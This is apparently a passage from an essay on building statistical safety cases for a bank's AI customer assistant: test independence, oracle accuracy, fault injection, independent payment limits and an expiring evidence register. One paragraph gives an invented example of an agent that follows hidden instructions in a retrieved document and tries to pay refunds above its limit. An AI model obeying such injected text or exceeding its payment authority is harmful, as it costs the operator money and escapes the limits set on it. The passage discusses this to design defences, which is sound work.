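The tests also have to be independent and representative. Suppose the bank has 300 conversations and asks a language model to reword each one ten times. If the assistant treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 tests provide no more information than the original 300, and can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. If the conversations are easier than real ones, even three million of them would be weak evidence about production.

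In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that fast, cheap computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. More of the doubt is now about the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each result is right. For an AI service, the oracle is often another language model. If it detects only 70% of harmful answers, 2,995 tests in which it finds none rule out rates above about 0.14%, not 0.1%. The bank can estimate the oracle's detection rate by giving it answers that experts have already judged, but this is also a component test and needs its own transfer argument.

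This kind of testing cannot support much stricter claims. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They show that someone with no other information who watches a program run for a given time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require first observing a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing but says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

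A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. Suppose the bank's development process has produced ten assistants and all ten met their targets. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that, with no other information, gives the next assistant an 11/12 probability of meeting its targets, or about 92%. This figure assumes that the next assistant resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity for software.

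Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good track record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either does alone, though not dramatically more. In a later article, they rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

### When evidence about the parts has to carry the claim

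For some claims, the bank can't run enough end-to-end tests, but it can use the structure of the service instead. For example, a lost connection can cause a double refund. To show with ordinary refunds that this happens less than once in a million, the bank would need about three million runs without a double refund. The connection fails in only one refund in 50,000, according to the bank's logs, but testers can cause the fault deliberately (fault injection) rather than wait for it. They cut the connection in 300 test refunds, and no customer gets a second payment.

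These 300 tests show with 95% confidence that a lost connection leads to a double payment less than 1% of the time. Since the connection is lost in one refund in 50,000, this gives less than one double payment in five million refunds. End-to-end tests alone would have needed about 15 million refunds without a double payment to support the same figure.

The tests support the claim only if the forced failures resemble real ones. A real connection may fail halfway through a message or recover after a minute, and the service may handle these cases differently from a clean disconnection. The figure also covers only second refunds caused by lost connections, so it leaves out those issued when an impatient customer asks again.

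Srivastava gives a similar example of an invented customer-support agent that may pay refunds only up to a limit. In 20 tests, the agent retrieves a document with hidden instructions to pay more, and in three of the tests it tries to. Testers then force 25 over-limit payment requests. None goes through, but the 95% interval for the failure rate extends to 13.7%, above the 10% threshold the company had set for a trial. The company adds an independent check on the payment server. None of 60 more forced requests goes through, and the upper end of the interval is now 6.0%.

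After the repair, the agent still attempts forbidden refunds, and the company depends on the new check to stop them. The company can therefore defend a claim about over-limit refunds without showing that the model resists hidden instructions. However, 60 forced attempts support only a very modest claim, and Srivastava invented all the figures to illustrate a method that nobody has yet tested in practice. He allows only a limited trial, because no evidence from production-like use yet shows that the ban on unauthorised refunds holds.

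A small, separate check also makes proof possible. Programmers could prove that the code on the payment server rejects every request above £100, including amounts that no tester would think of trying. There is no comparable proof that a language model never promises a refund it shouldn't, partly because nobody can write down exactly which sentences count as such a promise.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may contain an error, and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A proof that no single refund exceeds £100 would still hold if the assistant paid out £400 in four instalments. The bank would need to prove a limit on the total refunded for each claim and confirm that the assistant has no other way to move money.

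If reviewers can't be certain that the check is free of faults, they can estimate the probability that it is. Suppose they are 95% sure that the £100 limit has no fault, and the model attempts a larger refund in 2% of requests. Even a faulty limit can't let through more over-limit refunds than the model attempts, so the probability that a given request leads to one is at most 5% × 2% = 0.1%. The bank's mistaken filter calculation used the same arithmetic, but here the 5% is the probability that the limit has any fault at all, which doesn't rise when a request is difficult. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system design that keeps such calculations simple enough for any engineer.

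This is a reason to consider, when designing a service, what evidence it will need. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in simple, separate subsystems where possible, and designing the rest of the system so that no software has to be almost perfect. They cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need greater safety have to get it from separate, redundant mechanisms. Similarly, a bank can require a person to approve large refunds, or delay them for a day so that someone can reverse a mistake. Each of these measures also needs testing, because people may ignore a safeguard that works, as officers at Penda Health did with valid alerts.

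### When the evidence expires

The last step of the transfer argument is to list what would void it. Clymer and colleagues want a safety case to cover a fixed period of use, after which the developer must renew it. They also want auditors to withdraw approval earlier if new evidence undermines the case. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and lists outdated evidence among the main difficulties for auditors. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues also surveyed 128 practitioners, whose comments led them to add a requirement about external components and suppliers.

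Srivastava proposes a register of evidence. Each entry records the exact configuration that produced the result, including the model, prompt, tools and data, as well as a review date and, if necessary, a final expiry date. It also lists the parts the result depends on and how strongly it depends on them. An approval expires no later than the evidence behind it. When a part changes, the register determines what happens to each result.

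| How strongly the result depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the result still holds. A result marked "retest" can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, and it supports the existing approval only until a set deadline. This lets the bank keep its evidence about the refund limit when it changes only the wording of its greetings, instead of testing everything again.

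The register works only if the bank declares the right dependencies. The bank would naturally record that the 40% miss rate depends on the filter, but it also depends on the model, because it describes the harmful answers that this particular model writes. If a new model makes fewer but subtler mistakes, the miss rate could rise even though the filter hasn't changed. The share of hard requests depends on the customers, and a list of software changes won't show when their requests change, so the bank has to keep measuring that share.

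People also have to judge the size of a change before they know its effect. The brevity instruction in Claude Code's prompt looks like a patch, but it lowered one evaluation score. Under Srivastava's table, a patch to a prompt listed as merely relevant to a result would require no action. He describes the table as illustrative defaults that organisations can tighten. For prompts, it would be safer to treat every edit as at least a minor change.

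Zhao ties each claim to its component with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anything in the file changes, so does the code. Software can compare the codes and block a release whose evidence belongs to another version. This would work for the bank's prompt and filter rules but not for a hosted model, because the bank doesn't have the model's file. An expiry date at least limits how long the bank can unknowingly rely on a result that has become wrong.

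Srivastava acknowledges that his rules don't cover small changes that add up. Twenty patches could each leave the evidence valid but together produce a service quite unlike the one the bank tested. He suggests that organisations set a limit on cumulative change. On reaching that limit, the bank could repeat its 1,000 end-to-end tests, which would cover the combined effect of the patches.
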